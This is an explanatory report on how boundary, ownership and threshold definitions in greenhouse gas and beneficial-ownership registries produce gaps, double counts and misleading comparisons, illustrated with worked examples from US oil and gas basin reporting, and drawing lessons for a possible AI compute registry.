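# How definitions of facility, installation and control cause errors in mandatory registries, and what an AI compute registry would have to define

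## How a definition can make a truthful registry wrong

A mandatory registry is an official record of information that the law requires certain people or companies to report. Governments use these registries to collect facts that nobody would otherwise record in one place, such as how much carbon dioxide a cement works emits or who ultimately owns or controls a company. A registry can be wrong even when everyone files on time and every figure is true, because the law's definitions determine what each entry represents. A definitional error is a gap, double count or false comparison that these definitions cause.

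Three registries have run long enough to show how a definition can make a truthful registry wrong. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) runs one of them, the US Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program, which collects yearly figures from more than 8,000 emitters and suppliers in 47 source categories, or types of activity, according to EPA's *Extending the Reporting Deadline Under the Greenhouse Gas Reporting Rule for 2025* (2026). Its usual reporting unit is the facility, which it defines by location and common ownership or control.

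The EU Emissions Trading System (EU ETS) is a carbon market in which the operators of industrial plants report their emissions and surrender a tradable allowance for each tonne. Its unit for these plants is the installation, a stationary technical unit and the activities directly tied to it. The European Commission's *Technical information* (2025) reports 8,704 installations for 2024.

The UK register of people with significant control, which the company registrar Companies House set up in 2016, requires companies to name the individuals who own or control them. Two of its five tests are whether a person holds more than 25 percent of the shares and whether they hold more than 25 percent of the votes, according to the UK government's *Beneficial Ownership* fact sheet.

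A registry of the computing power behind AI would similarly need to define a computing cluster (machines networked so that they can work on one computation), the site that houses it, and its owner.

### Three choices behind every entry

Before anyone can report on a factory yard with two boilers, a kiln and a wastewater plant, someone has to decide whether it counts as one reportable unit or four. The part of a definition that settles this is the boundary rule. It may be based on distance, connecting pipes, type of activity or ownership, and these criteria can give different answers for the same yard.

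Someone must also be responsible for the facility. Its operator may not own it, and its owner may be a subsidiary of another company. EPA's *General Provisions* (2018) explains that under the US program, a representative of "the owner or operator" signs the report, which must also name the highest-level US parent company. Ownership may also help determine the facility's boundary. Where the definition of a facility depends on common control, selling one boiler to an outside company can split a facility in two even if no equipment moves.

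Registries also need rules about size. A reporting threshold is the amount above which something must be registered, and an aggregation rule determines which parts to add together before comparing the total with the threshold. EPA gives the example of a poultry plant whose gas boiler emits 15,000 tonnes a year, its biomass boiler 10,000 and its wastewater treatment 9,000. The plant emits 34,000 tonnes in all, but the rule excludes biomass combustion, so only 24,000 tonnes count. That is below the threshold, so the plant doesn't report.

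The threshold in that case was 25,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, a measure that converts each gas into the amount of carbon dioxide with the same warming effect. EPA considered thresholds based on yearly emissions, potential emissions and capacity, and whether to apply them to a whole facility or to a single unit of equipment. Some voluntary programs used 10,000 tonnes, while California's program used 25,000. The choice between facility and unit mattered as well as the number, because several boilers that each emit less than 25,000 tonnes can together exceed it.

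### Grouping first, threshold second

A small model shows how the choices interact. The boundary rule sorts all the sources into groups that do not overlap. Each group's total, E, is the sum of its sources. A group whose total is at least the threshold T reports all of E, and a group below T reports nothing. The registry's total, R, is then:

R = the sum of E over all groups with E ≥ T

Suppose four sources emit 15,000, 12,000, 9,000 and 4,000 tonnes a year, which makes 40,000 in all, and let T be 25,000. The same chimneys can produce any of these results:

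| Grouping (thousand tonnes) | Group totals | Reported | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 + 12 + 9 + 4 | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| 15 + 12 and 9 + 4 | 27 and 13 | 27 | 13 |
| 15 + 9 and 12 + 4 | 24 and 16 | 0 | 40 |

Every figure in every row is true, so even an auditor with perfect instruments would find nothing to correct. These three groupings are not unusual among the fifteen ways to group four sources. Eight of the fifteen leave the registry empty, and the other seven give totals between 25,000 and 40,000 tonnes.

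Merging two groups can never lower R. If either group was already reporting, the merged group still reports, and its total is at least as large. If neither was, the merged group may reach T. It follows that splitting a group can never raise R. Narrow boundaries can therefore lower the registry's total but never raise it. They also favor owners with many mid-sized plants over owners with one large plant. An owner with ten separate facilities of 24,000 tonnes each reports none of its 240,000 tonnes, while an owner with a single facility of 25,000 tonnes has to report.

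How much the boundary matters depends on T. With a threshold of 10,000 tonnes, all three rows of the table would show the full 40,000 tonnes reported. At 4,000 tonnes, every source would qualify alone, and all fifteen groupings would give the same total. A low threshold therefore reduces the errors from a bad boundary rule, but it requires more filings from small sources. It also leaves differences between the entries. One grouping yields a single facility of 40,000 tonnes and another yields two, of 27,000 and 13,000, so a ranking of the largest emitters would still depend on the grouping.

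Real rules are more complicated than the model. Some US source categories must report at any size, which amounts to setting T at zero for them. In EPA's examples, a lime plant that emits 22,000 tonnes from its kilns has to report, but a pulp mill that emits the same amount does not. Municipal landfills are tested on the methane their waste generates, including any they capture. That is one reason the registry contains facilities that emit less than 25,000 tonnes, as EPA's *Why did some facilities that have emissions below 25,000 metric tons CO2e* explains.

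The UK register needs a different adjustment. Holdings are added up for each person, and the output is a list of names with no grand total. But the order of operations is the same, because whether someone's holdings exceed 25 percent depends on which holdings the law treats as theirs.

### Four kinds of definitional error

A filing that follows a definition exactly cannot be wrong by that definition, so the natural test for error is whether the registry serves its purpose. EPA's *What is the GHGRP?* lists several uses for the US program, including finding high-emitting facilities in an area and comparing emissions between similar facilities. A truthful registry can fail to serve such purposes in four ways.

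The most obvious error is omission, where something that matters to the registry's purpose has no entry. Much omission is deliberate. Direct emitters in the US program report about 3 billion tonnes a year, roughly half of national emissions, and EPA publishes a separate inventory of the national total. Exempting small emitters from the paperwork is a defensible policy. Omission becomes a problem when who counts as small depends on grouping, as in the bottom row of the table, or when a reader mistakes the registry's total for the actual total.

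Counting entries can also give a poor idea of how much is missing. EU countries may exclude small installations from the ETS if they apply other measures to them. In 2024, fifteen countries reported 621 such exclusions, according to the European Commission. Another 8,704 installations stayed in, so the exclusions were about one in fifteen of the total, but they emitted only 3.5 million tonnes, or 0.3 percent of what the others did. According to the same document, 4,872 of the 8,704 installations emitted less than 25,000 tonnes, so borrowing a flat threshold at that level from elsewhere, while keeping the EU's groupings, would remove more than half of them.

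Double counting, the opposite fault, requires overlapping groups, which the model above rules out but real registries sometimes allow. If the 12,000-tonne source is in one group with the 15,000-tonne source and in another with the 9,000- and 4,000-tonne sources, the groups total 27,000 and 25,000 tonnes. Both report, so the registry shows 52,000 tonnes when the chimneys emitted 40,000.

The US program has this kind of overlap built in. A fuel supplier reports the carbon dioxide that its product would release when burned, and a power plant that burns the fuel reports the carbon dioxide it did release. Both reports are correct, but adding them counts the same carbon twice. EPA's *Why can’t I view data from direct emitters and suppliers together?* (2012) gives this as the reason for keeping the two datasets separate. Some double counting may remain even then, because suppliers also sell to one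 another. PERI, a research institute at the University of Massachusetts, says in its technical notes on the supplier data (2026) that some may occur within the natural gas supply chain, and calls this aspect of the data "poorly understood".

A registry can also record the right amount under the wrong party. *A Total Statistical Error Framework for Comparing Census Data Collection Methods* (2026) separates this kind of error from omission. It defines the error for one person as (1 − I) + I × D, where I is 1 if the census captured the person and D is 1 if it placed that person at the wrong address. A missed person adds an error through the first term, and a misplaced person adds one through the second. Many local headcounts can be wrong even when the national one is right.

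Who reports the four sources depends on whether the law assigns them to operators or owners. If company B operates all four but company A owns the two largest, a registry that groups sources by operator shows B with 40,000 tonnes. One that groups them by owner shows A with 27,000, and B, with 13,000, drops out. Neither rule is wrong in itself, but the owners' registry names the wrong company for someone who wants to know who decides how hard the kilns run. Adding up entries by parent company can also mislead. EPA cautions that its facility data do not reflect all the emissions of any given parent, since many of a company's sources may fall outside the program.

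Lastly, entries can each be correct and still not be comparable. This happened in the first years of the EU's carbon market. The directive covered "combustion installations" above a certain capacity. Some member states took this to include every combustion process of sufficient capacity, even one that was part of another production process, such as a furnace inside a larger factory. Others left out some or all of these integrated processes. The same type of plant was therefore in the system in one country and outside it in another. The European Commission called this "highly unsatisfactory" in its *Further guidance on allocation plans for the 2008 to 2012 trading period* (2005), mainly because it distorted competition. The inconsistency also meant that national totals measured different things.

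Changing a definition can also make comparisons over time misleading. EPA's *Rulemaking Notices for GHG Reporting* lists a 2024 rule that added new source categories and updated the global warming potentials, the factors used to convert each gas into carbon dioxide equivalent. If an update raises the factor for a gas by 12 percent, the reported emissions of a plant that emits only that gas rise from 23,000 to 25,760 tonnes, even though the plant releases no more gas than before.

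Whether a plant appears in the registry can also depend on its history. Under provisions EPA summarized in 2018, a plant that once reached 26,000 tonnes and has emitted 20,000 a year ever since must keep filing until it has spent five consecutive years below 25,000. An otherwise identical plant that never reached 25,000 files nothing. When a facility merges with one that already reports, the owner may file a single report for both, so one entry disappears and the other's total rises. *A review and evaluation of the use of longitudinal approaches* (2019) describes a similar effect in business statistics, where changes in the structure of firms interact with classification rules to produce spurious changes in a series.

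A much larger break may be coming in the US. In September 2025 EPA proposed to end reporting for 46 of the 47 source categories, and in October 2026 it moved the deadline for the 2025 reports to March 10, 2027 while it reconsiders the program. If the proposal becomes final, thousands of entries will stop, and someone who reads the series without checking the rules could mistake that for a fall in emissions.

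Comparing two registries is harder still, because each has its own boundary rule. Smith (2015) gives an example from British business statistics, where one payroll tax unit covers the employees of several production units that pay value added tax separately. The totals alone are not enough to convert one list into the other.

### False filing, failure to file, and staying below the line

Definitional errors are those that would remain in a registry even if every covered party filed and every entry were correct. Information could still be missing, counted twice, put in the wrong place or impossible to compare. These errors are easy to confuse with two more familiar problems: false filing, in which someone enters an untrue figure or name, and failure to file, in which someone the definition covers submits nothing.

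The law provides ways to deal with false and missing information. A US filer certifies the report under penalty of law, and EPA then checks the data for accuracy, completeness and consistency. In the UK it is an offense to deliver false information to Companies House, and a separate offense to fail to declare a person with significant influence or control. EU authorities can reject an emissions report even after an accredited verifier has passed it. For 2024 the European Commission lists 14 rejections for non-compliance at installations, which need not mean that anybody lied. These measures all compare filings with the rules, so they will not detect a fault in the rules themselves. A registry with a spotless compliance record may still contain the kind of case shown in the bottom row of the table.

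The gaps that a definition leaves in a registry can result from deliberate choices. The member states that read "combustion installation" narrowly chose between two readings that the text allowed, and they did so in published plans. A company can also arrange its affairs to stay below a threshold. Suppose a parent holds the four sources through two subsidiaries, one with 15 + 9 and the other with 12 + 4, under a rule that treats each subsidiary's plant as a separate facility. The parent may have bought the sources in those pairs decades ago, or it may have regrouped them the month before the rule took effect. The registry lists none of them in either case, and it doesn't contain the evidence that would distinguish the two cases, such as dates, reasons and who gives the orders.

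People can avoid registration this way without making a false statement. The UK government accepts that some people may deliberately cut their shareholding to escape scrutiny. A shareholder who goes from 30 percent to 20 and gives up all influence along with the shares has done nothing wrong, and their name no longer belongs on the register. If they keep the influence, a further test applies. It covers anyone who has the right to exercise significant influence or control, or who actually exercises it, whatever the size of their stake. This test makes some avoidance an ordinary offense of failing to declare, although influence is harder to prove than the size of a shareholding.

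Honest disagreement about what a definition covers calls for a different remedy from deliberate avoidance. The Commission set out its own interpretation of "combustion installation" in an annex and pressed for consistent coverage in the next trading period. A clearer definition doesn't prevent avoidance, because a shareholder can still stop at 24 percent however precisely a 25 percent threshold is defined. A test of real influence is meant to catch that shareholder, but it would not have helped a ministry decide whether a furnace inside a factory counted.

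## Facility and source category in US greenhouse gas reporting

Section 98.6 of title 40 of the federal regulations determines how many facilities a factory yard contains. EPA's *Section 98.6 of Subpart A* defines a facility as any physical property, plant, building, structure, source or stationary equipment that emits or may emit a greenhouse gas and meets two conditions. The properties it stands on must be contiguous or adjacent, either touching or separated only by a public roadway or other public right-of-way. Everything on them must also be under common ownership or common control.

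The list of physical things is broad enough to cover both a single boiler and a whole steelworks. The word "stationary" and a separate exclusion for portable equipment exclude vehicles and movable generators, but otherwise the boundary depends on the land and the owner. The definition contains nothing about what a plant makes, how its parts work together or how much it emits.

### Land that touches

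EPA's *Can you please describe what constitutes a facility*, an answer to a question from reporters, applies the definition to a hospital with four buildings. The buildings are one facility if they stand on contiguous or adjacent land and share an owner or controller, even if no walkway, tunnel or pipe connects them. If each building's boiler emitted 7,000 tonnes, the facility would emit 28,000 tonnes, above the program's usual threshold of 25,000. If the buildings were in different parts of the city, they would be four facilities of 7,000 tonnes each, and the hospital would not have to report. EPA treats universities the same way. A campus is one facility, but buildings on separate pieces of land are separate facilities, so a suburban university can appear in the registry when an urban one that burns more fuel doesn't.

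Reporters have also raised harder cases. EPA's list of frequent questions includes one campus divided by several blocks of someone else's property and another divided by a river. The first case can be resolved from the word "solely" in the definition. Two halves separated only by a public street are one facility, but if a row of private houses also lies between them, they are two. The river is less clear because the definition does not mention water. A navigable river might count as a public right-of-way, but a private stream would be hard to classify as one. If a heating plant on one bank emits 16,000 tonnes and a plant on the other emits 12,000, the registry will include either 28,000 tonnes or nothing, depending on how the definition is read.

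### Whose equipment it is

The ownership test separates businesses that share a site. In EPA's example, two tenants share a business park. Tenant A makes hydrogen in one building and runs combustion units in two others, and Tenant B makes titanium dioxide in a fourth. Although the land is continuous, these are two facilities because neither tenant even partly owns or operates the other's process units. Who owns the land makes no difference in this example.

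Leased space is awkward for the same reason. Suppose a landlord owns a boiler, and the tenant runs it and pays for the fuel. In its answer about the business park, EPA tells a company to count the units it owns "and/or" operates, which would assign the boiler to both parties. EPA's *Mandatory Greenhouse Gas Reporting Rule* (2009), a volume of replies to public comments, refers to sources for which a reporter has "ownership and operational control", which would assign it to neither. The definition itself joins ownership and control with "or". A landlord whose tenants pay their own utility bills may also have no record of the fuel.

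The definition also does not state how large a share makes ownership "common". David Newsad of Hoefler Consulting Group raised this in 2009, citing joint ventures and minority stakes among other examples, and warned that unclear boundaries would produce inconsistent reports that might take years to sort out. EPA declined to take a position on complex ownership. It replied that owners and operators could determine among themselves who had the relevant ownership and control, and record the result by choosing a designated representative, the individual who signs the report. This spares the agency many disputes, but it also means that two joint ventures with identical shareholdings can draw their boundaries differently and both believe they comply.

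National Grid, a holding company for gas and electricity businesses, made the opposite objection, that the definition combined too much. It owned companies in quite different lines of business on adjacent land and did not think it logical to report them as a single facility. It asked for an exception for operations that were physically distinct, made different products and belonged to separate companies. EPA refused because it found the "physically distinct" and different-product criteria too vague, and because it wanted commonly owned plants on one site to count together. EPA's criticism of the wording is fair, though "common control" is not much more precise.

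Only the armed forces got an exception of this kind. Operators of military installations may divide a base into several facilities based on "distinct and independent functional groupings". If a base has one heating plant that emits 20,000 tonnes for its airfield and another that emits 18,000 tonnes for its shipyard, the operator can report 38,000 tonnes as one facility or classify the base as two facilities, neither of which reaches the threshold.

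### Source categories and the 25,000-tonne threshold

Once the boundary is fixed, the source categories determine whether the facility must report and which of its emissions it must include. Under the rule's text in the eCFR, the government's continuously updated edition of federal regulations, facilities can become subject to the program in three ways and suppliers in a fourth.

| Who reports | Test | What the report covers |
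|---|---|---|
| A facility with a category on the first list, such as cement, lime, aluminum or titanium dioxide | Any size, unless the category has its own test | Fuel combustion, use of carbonates and every listed category on site |
| A facility with a category on the second list, such as glass, hydrogen or pulp and paper | 25,000 tonnes from all of these together | The same |
| Any other facility that burns fuel | 25,000 tonnes from combustion, and equipment rated at 30 million British thermal units an hour or more | Combustion only |
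| A supplier of fuels or industrial gases | Varies with the product; 25,000 tonnes for many importers and exporters | The greenhouse gas that its products would release in use |

The capacity test in the third row mainly saves small plants from having to calculate their emissions. Equipment at that rating (about 8.8 megawatts), running every hour of the year, would emit around 14,000 tonnes on natural gas and 24,500 on bituminous coal, so anything smaller could hardly reach the threshold.

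A facility with a category on the first list must also report everything else it emits. Suppose that Tenant A in the business park emits 9,000 tonnes from hydrogen production and 8,000 from its combustion units, and Tenant B emits 5,000 from titanium dioxide production. If the tenants are separate companies, B reports its 5,000 tonnes and A, at 17,000, reports nothing. If one company bought both businesses, the park would become a single facility with a first-list category and would have to report all 22,000 tonnes. The registry's figure for the park would more than quadruple, even though its emissions had not changed.

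Other rules determine which emissions a facility counts toward the threshold. Research and development is not part of any source category, so its process emissions don't count. Carbon dioxide that a plant captures and sends elsewhere counts, so a plant that produces 30,000 tonnes and captures 10,000 is still above the threshold. The exclusion for biomass covers only carbon dioxide, so the methane and nitrous oxide from burning it still count.

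Suppliers report the emissions their products would produce in use, and they have their own reporting thresholds. For importers and exporters of petroleum products, a threshold of 25,000 tonnes applies to imports and exports separately. A trader whose imports and exports would each emit 20,000 tonnes reports neither, while one whose imports would emit 40,000 tonnes must report. A trader may have to report without operating any plant. A refinery reports both as an emitter, for the fuel it burns on site, and as a supplier, for the fuel it sells.

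### What happens when a landfill sells its gas plant

Many landfills collect the methane from their rotting waste and burn it to generate electricity. According to EPA's *What is the definition of a facility as it relates to landfills*, a landfill and its gas-to-energy plant are two facilities if one company owns and operates the landfill and a completely separate one owns and operates the plant. EPA's *What is the definition of facility as it relates to mines* (2012) applies the same rule to a coal mine and a plant that burns its methane, but also requires that neither company control the other.

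The effect on the registry depends on the kind of landfill. Suppose a municipal landfill generates methane equivalent to 400,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, of which 300,000 goes to the gas plant and 100,000 escapes. Burning the captured methane produces about 29,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide, which is more than the threshold, but none of it counts because the rule treats landfill gas as biomass. Methane and nitrous oxide from the engines add only about 150 tonnes. If the plant also burns natural gas when landfill gas runs short, releasing 11,000 tonnes, its countable total is a little over 11,000.

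If the landfill's owner also owns the plant, the landfill's methane brings the whole facility into the program, and the plant's 11,000 tonnes are reported. If another company owns the plant, it counts as a small combustion facility well below the threshold, and its emissions are not reported. Separate ownership doesn't remove the landfill from the program, because the landfill's own test is based on the methane it generates.

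Industrial waste landfills are on the second list, where the landfill's methane and the facility's combustion emissions count toward a single total. The same sale can therefore remove all of these emissions from reporting. In the table, an industrial landfill accounts for 16,000 tonnes and its gas plant for 10,000.

| Tonnes reported | Same owner | Separate owners |
|---|---|---|
| Municipal landfill (100,000) and gas plant (11,000) | 111,000 | 100,000 |
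| Industrial landfill (16,000) and gas plant (10,000) | 26,000 | 0 |

The zero may take some years to appear. Under the five-year exit rule, an industrial landfill emitting 16,000 tonnes a year would have to keep filing for five years after selling its plant, or for three years if it emitted less than 15,000 tonnes. Most facilities can also stop filing once they close all the operations the program covers. Landfills cannot, which is sensible because waste keeps producing methane long after a landfill closes.

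### Why sector totals have unequal coverage

Reported totals for two industries may not be comparable, because some source categories must report at any size and others are subject to a 25,000-tonne threshold. Suppose two industries each have five plants, emitting 60,000, 30,000, 20,000, 20,000 and 10,000 tonnes, for a total of 140,000. If the first industry must report at any size, the registry includes all of its emissions. If the second is subject to the threshold, the registry includes only its two largest plants, which emit 90,000 tonnes. A reader comparing the reported totals would wrongly conclude that the first industry emits over 50 percent more than the second.

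The reporting threshold also distorts growth rates. If every plant in the second industry raised its emissions by a quarter, the two 20,000-tonne plants would reach 25,000 tonnes and start to report. The registry's total would rise 81 percent, from 90,000 to 162,500 tonnes. An analyst could get the correct 25 percent by following only the plants that reported in both years, but that method would miss any real shift of production toward smaller plants.

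Adding up sector totals can also double-count emissions, because one facility can belong to several sectors. A chemical works that makes both ammonia and hydrogen files a single report. If the total emissions of every facility with an ammonia plant are added to those of every facility with a hydrogen plant, that works is counted twice. Adding up only the emissions that each report assigns to a process avoids this, but combustion emissions remain difficult to place, since a boiler may serve both processes.

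These totals are not directly comparable with the national inventory, which estimates all US emissions by activity and includes cars, homes and farms that no facility report covers. The often-quoted figure that the program covers 85 to 90 percent of US emissions includes emissions from suppliers' products, and adding those to direct emissions causes double counting. Independent researchers now also produce an inventory, the University of Maryland's *Greenhouse Gas Inventory and Analysis for the United States*, which covers 1990 to 2024 and is designed for continuity with EPA's earlier official inventories. It is the better source for an industry's national emissions, while the registry is better for identifying the plants responsible.

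### One plant with two legal boundaries

Most large US plants also need air permits under the Clean Air Act, and the permit programs have their own unit, the stationary source. In 2009 the Hawaiian Commercial and Sugar Company asked EPA to use the permit definition for greenhouse gas reporting. The company objected that if it owned a processing plant above the threshold and a farm next to it, the plant's report would have to include the farm's irrigation pumps, although EPA had said it wanted to leave out small emitters and most of agriculture. The permit definition avoids this by grouping only activities that belong to the same major industrial group. Farming and food manufacturing are in different groups, so the farm would be treated separately.

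EPA kept its own definition. It replied that the program was meant to obtain reports from the largest emitters while keeping the number of reporters down, and that dividing sites by industrial code might split processes and let large emitters avoid reporting. It exempted irrigation pumps, which removed the source of the complaint about farms without changing the facility boundary. The reply did not fully address the proposal, since EPA referred to four-digit codes and the company had suggested much broader groups. Still, splitting facilities by industry, or in any other way, can't raise the registry's total. A mill that emits 22,000 tonnes and an adjoining farm whose boilers emit 4,000 report 26,000 tonnes as one facility but nothing as two, because each alone is below the reporting threshold.

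The Nebraska Farm Bureau Federation, by contrast, wanted EPA to keep the proposed wording, which required a facility's properties to touch. Its members feared that without this requirement, the rule would combine distant livestock operations because they had the same owner.

That requirement is another difference from air permits, where the meaning of "adjacent" has caused long disputes. In *Summit Petroleum v. EPA* (2012), Summit owned about a hundred gas wells and a plant in Michigan that removed sulfur compounds from their gas. The wells lay across some 43 square miles, up to eight miles from the plant, and Summit did not own the land in between. EPA treated the plant and wells as one source because they worked together. The plant alone could emit just under 100 tons a year of certain pollutants, so adding even one well would make it a "major" source that needed a fuller permit. The federal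 appeals court for the Sixth Circuit sent the case back to EPA, ruling that "adjacent" refers to physical proximity and that a working relationship could not make distant properties adjacent. In 2019 EPA adopted the proximity reading for industries other than oil and gas.

The ordinary greenhouse gas definition leaves little room for that argument, because it requires properties to be in actual contact or separated only by a public right-of-way. (Oil and gas production has a special definition that can cover a whole basin.) The ordinary definition's weak point is control, which the permit programs have also had to interpret. EPA had previously given weight to whether one business depended on another. In an April 2018 letter to Pennsylvania's environmental regulator about Meadowbrook Energy, which planned to process gas from the separately owned Keystone landfill, EPA adopted a narrower test.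 Under that test, one company controls another only if it can dictate decisions that affect whether air pollution rules apply to the other or whether the other complies with them. Meadowbrook depended on the landfill for its gas, but neither company had that power over the other, so they were separate sources.

Greenhouse gas reporting would probably give the same result for those two companies under the landfill answer. But EPA said in 2009 that it does not have to follow precedents from other programs when it interprets the reporting rule, although it may draw on their general principles. The two definitions are also worded differently.

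| | Facility (greenhouse gas reporting) | Stationary source (air permits) |
|---|---|---|
| Location | Properties touch, or have only a public right-of-way between them | Contiguous or adjacent, with "adjacent" a matter of proximity |
| Activity | Irrelevant | Same major industrial group |
| Ownership | Common ownership or common control | Common control |

A facility can be larger than a stationary source. A sugar mill and the farm next to it, under one owner, are one facility but two stationary sources. A facility can also be smaller than a source. If a company has two cement plants 200 meters apart with a neighbor's field between them, they are two facilities, but a permitting authority might well decide that they are close enough to be one source. Someone comparing a plant's carbon dioxide with its sulfur dioxide therefore can't assume that two federal records with the same plant name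 describe the same equipment.

### Where the program stands

In September 2025, EPA proposed ending reporting for 46 of the 47 source categories after the 2024 figures (*Reconsideration of the Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program*, 2025). For the remaining category, petroleum and natural gas systems, the proposal would end reporting by gas distributors and suspend it for the other nine segments until reporting year 2034.

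EPA has so far changed only the deadline. Its February 27 notice (Federal Register, 2026) moved the due date for 2025 reports from March 31 to October 30, 2026, and left the rest of the proposal to one or more later actions. *EPA delays greenhouse gas reporting requirement* (Chemnick, 2026) reported that the agency expected at the time to finalize the repeal by October. The facility definition and the thresholds remain law until a final rule repeals them, so companies still have to be ready to report.

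In *Inside the Struggle to Dismantle America's Greenhouse Gas Data*, Santarsiero (2026) found that many oil and gas companies had publicly urged EPA to keep the reporting program, while the industry lobbied privately to weaken the newer methane rules. Researchers are preparing for the program's end, and the Environmental Data and Governance Initiative has preserved a copy of the dataset, according to SEJ's *EDGI Spares Soon-Hidden Climate Data* (2026). Anyone who uses such a copy will need the definitions in force in each year, because the figures alone don't show why a plant is missing.

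States are also expanding their own reporting programs, as the law firm Beveridge & Diamond's *With Federal Greenhouse Gas Reporting in Limbo, States Expand GHG Reporting* describes. If the federal program ends, each state will be free to choose its own boundary rule and threshold, so the entries for two identical plants in neighboring states could measure different things.

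## When one facility covers a whole oil and gas basin

The ordinary facility definition depends on adjoining land, so it works badly for oil and gas producers, whose wells may lie miles apart across several counties. Nearly every well pad (the ground that holds one or more wells and their equipment) would be its own facility, and few pads emit close to 25,000 tonnes a year. Grouping wells by shared equipment wouldn't help much either. According to EPA's *Background Technical Support Document* (2015), some wells have their own equipment and others share it, depending on distance, production rate, ownership and royalties.

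According to EPA's *Mandatory Reporting of Greenhouse Gases* (2010), the April 2010 proposal to cover the industry, onshore production accounts for about 66 percent of the emissions from the segments the rule would add. Leaving out the wells would have created a large gap, so EPA wrote a special definition, which it adopted in its final rule that November. An onshore production facility is all the production equipment that one owner or operator has at its wells in a single hydrocarbon basin, a region of oil- and gas-bearing rock that can extend across many counties. Two wells a hundred miles apart can therefore belong to the same facility if they share an operator, while neighboring wells with unrelated operators belong to separate facilities.

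### Where the basin facility begins and ends

The special definition answers some questions that the ordinary one leaves open. It includes leased, rented and contracted equipment, so a hired drilling rig counts toward the total of the producer that hired it. It also includes portable equipment, which the ordinary definition excludes. EPA included portable equipment because producers move compressors and other machines from well to well as each well's flow declines.

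Under the eCFR definitions, the production facility ends at the off-pad point where streams from different pads join. Pipelines and compressors beyond that point belong to a separate segment called gathering and boosting. Gas processing plants keep the ordinary definition of a facility (EPA, 2025), and companies must apply the 25,000-tonne threshold to each facility separately (EPA, 2015). A company whose wells emit 18,000 tonnes and whose processing plant in the same basin emits 16,000 therefore reports neither.

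EPA took its basin map from the American Association of Petroleum Geologists because those basins follow county lines, so an operator who knows a well's county also knows its basin. The alternative, a US Geological Survey map, followed only the geology and would have been harder to apply at the surface. County lines are still arbitrary limits for this purpose. A company that emits 15,000 tonnes in each of two adjoining counties reports 30,000 if the counties are in the same basin, and nothing if they are in different basins.

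### Well pad, field or basin

In 2010 EPA compared the basin with two smaller boundaries, the well pad and the field (a producing area within a basin). The table gives EPA's April estimates for onshore production.

| Boundary | Threshold (tonnes) | Reporters | Share of emissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well pad | Under 400 | About 170,000 | 33% |
| Well pad | About 5,000 | About 3,300 | 6% |
| Field | 1,000 | 39,652 | 92% |
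| Field | 10,000 | 2,846 | 64% |
| Field | 25,000 | 1,253 | 55% |
| Basin | 1,000 | 10,604 | 97% |
| Basin | 10,000 | 2,413 | 87% |
| Basin | 25,000 | 1,232 | 81% |

EPA did not publish an estimate for well pads at a threshold of 25,000 tonnes. Raising a threshold cannot add reporters, so a pad definition at that level would have captured at most about 6 percent of emissions. The pad estimates are the roughest in the table because EPA derived them from four typical cases, with average emissions of about 370 to just under 5,000 tonnes a year.

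At a threshold of 25,000 tonnes, the field and basin definitions would have produced almost the same number of filings. The basin definition covered 81 percent of emissions, 26 percentage points more than the field definition, with 21 fewer reporters. Lowering the basin threshold to 10,000 tonnes would have added only 6 points and nearly doubled the number of reporters. To reach 81 percent with the field definition, EPA would have needed a threshold between 1,000 and 10,000 tonnes, which would have resulted in thousands more filings.

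EPA's *Economic Impact Analysis for the Mandatory Reporting of Greenhouse Gas Emissions* (2010) revised these figures for the final rule. At a threshold of 25,000 tonnes, it estimated that reporting by basin would cover 85 percent of emissions with 981 reporters, while reporting by field would cover 57 percent with 1,157. Reporting by field would also have cost more at that threshold.

EPA discussed an even broader option, adding up each corporation's emissions from every field where it operates. Under the merging rule, this would have captured at least as much as the basin definition, but a single corporate total would not show where the emissions occurred. In a later answer to reporters, EPA said it wanted a practical, cost-effective definition that all producers could apply directly. The basin is a reasonable compromise by those criteria, though its advantage depends on operators with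 many wells producing most of the emissions.

### Forty well pads

Suppose a basin contains 40 well pads that each emit 1,000 tonnes a year. The registry's total depends on the facility boundary and on who operates the pads.

| Boundary and operators | Facility totals (tonnes) | Reported |
|---|---|---|
| Well pad | Forty of 1,000 | 0 |
| Field, one operator with 25 pads in one field and 15 in another | 25,000 and 15,000 | 25,000 |
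| Basin, one operator | 40,000 | 40,000 |
| Basin, two unrelated operators with 20 pads each | 20,000 and 20,000 | 0 |

Under the basin definition, the distance between wells in the same basin doesn't matter, but who owns them matters more. As the law firm Liskow noted after the 2010 rule, an operator may still have to report a well that is far below the threshold because it has other wells in the same basin. An identical well across the road may be absent from the registry because its operator has only a few. The registry therefore has good coverage of large producers and poor coverage of small ones, whatever the size of their individual sites.

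If the two operators in the last row had a common owner, the pads would again count as one facility and all 40,000 tonnes would be reported. Whether two companies are under common control can therefore affect the reported total more than any measurement at the wells.

### What a sale of wells does to the figures

Companies often buy and sell wells, and under a basin definition every sale moves emissions from one facility to another. EPA's economic analysis assumed that these transfers would have a minimal effect on the cost of reporting, but their effect on the reported figures can be much larger.

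Suppose company A has 40 pads and company B has 60 in the same basin, each pad again emitting 1,000 tonnes. On January 1, A sells 10 pads to B and 10 to C, a newcomer to the basin. A's reported emissions fall by half, from 40,000 tonnes to 20,000, and B's rise by 17 percent, from 60,000 to 70,000. Someone comparing the companies' reports might praise A and criticize B, although neither has changed anything at its wells.

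Section 98.4 of the reporting rule now has provisions for these transfers, which EPA added in 2024. A buyer that already reports in the basin adds the new wells to its existing facility. A buyer that doesn't must start reporting as a new facility and include any wells it already had there. The seller keeps reporting for the wells it retains. Both can leave only under the usual exit rules, which here take five years for A and three for C. If A and C stop as soon as they can, the registry will contain these totals:

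| Tonnes reported | Before the sale | Years 1 to 3 | Years 4 and 5 | Year 6 onward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40,000 | 20,000 | 20,000 | 0 |
| B | 60,000 | 70,000 | 70,000 | 70,000 |
| C | 0 | 10,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 100,000 | 100,000 | 90,000 | 70,000 |

The exit rules delay the error but do not prevent it. By year 6, the reported total has fallen by 30 percent because of a sale years earlier, while actual emissions have stayed the same.

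A sale can also raise the total. If C had already operated 18 pads without reaching the threshold, buying 10 more would bring it to 28,000 tonnes. The registry would gain the 18,000 tonnes from C's original pads, which had previously gone unreported. A sale to an existing operator splits one group of pads and enlarges another, so it can raise or lower the total.

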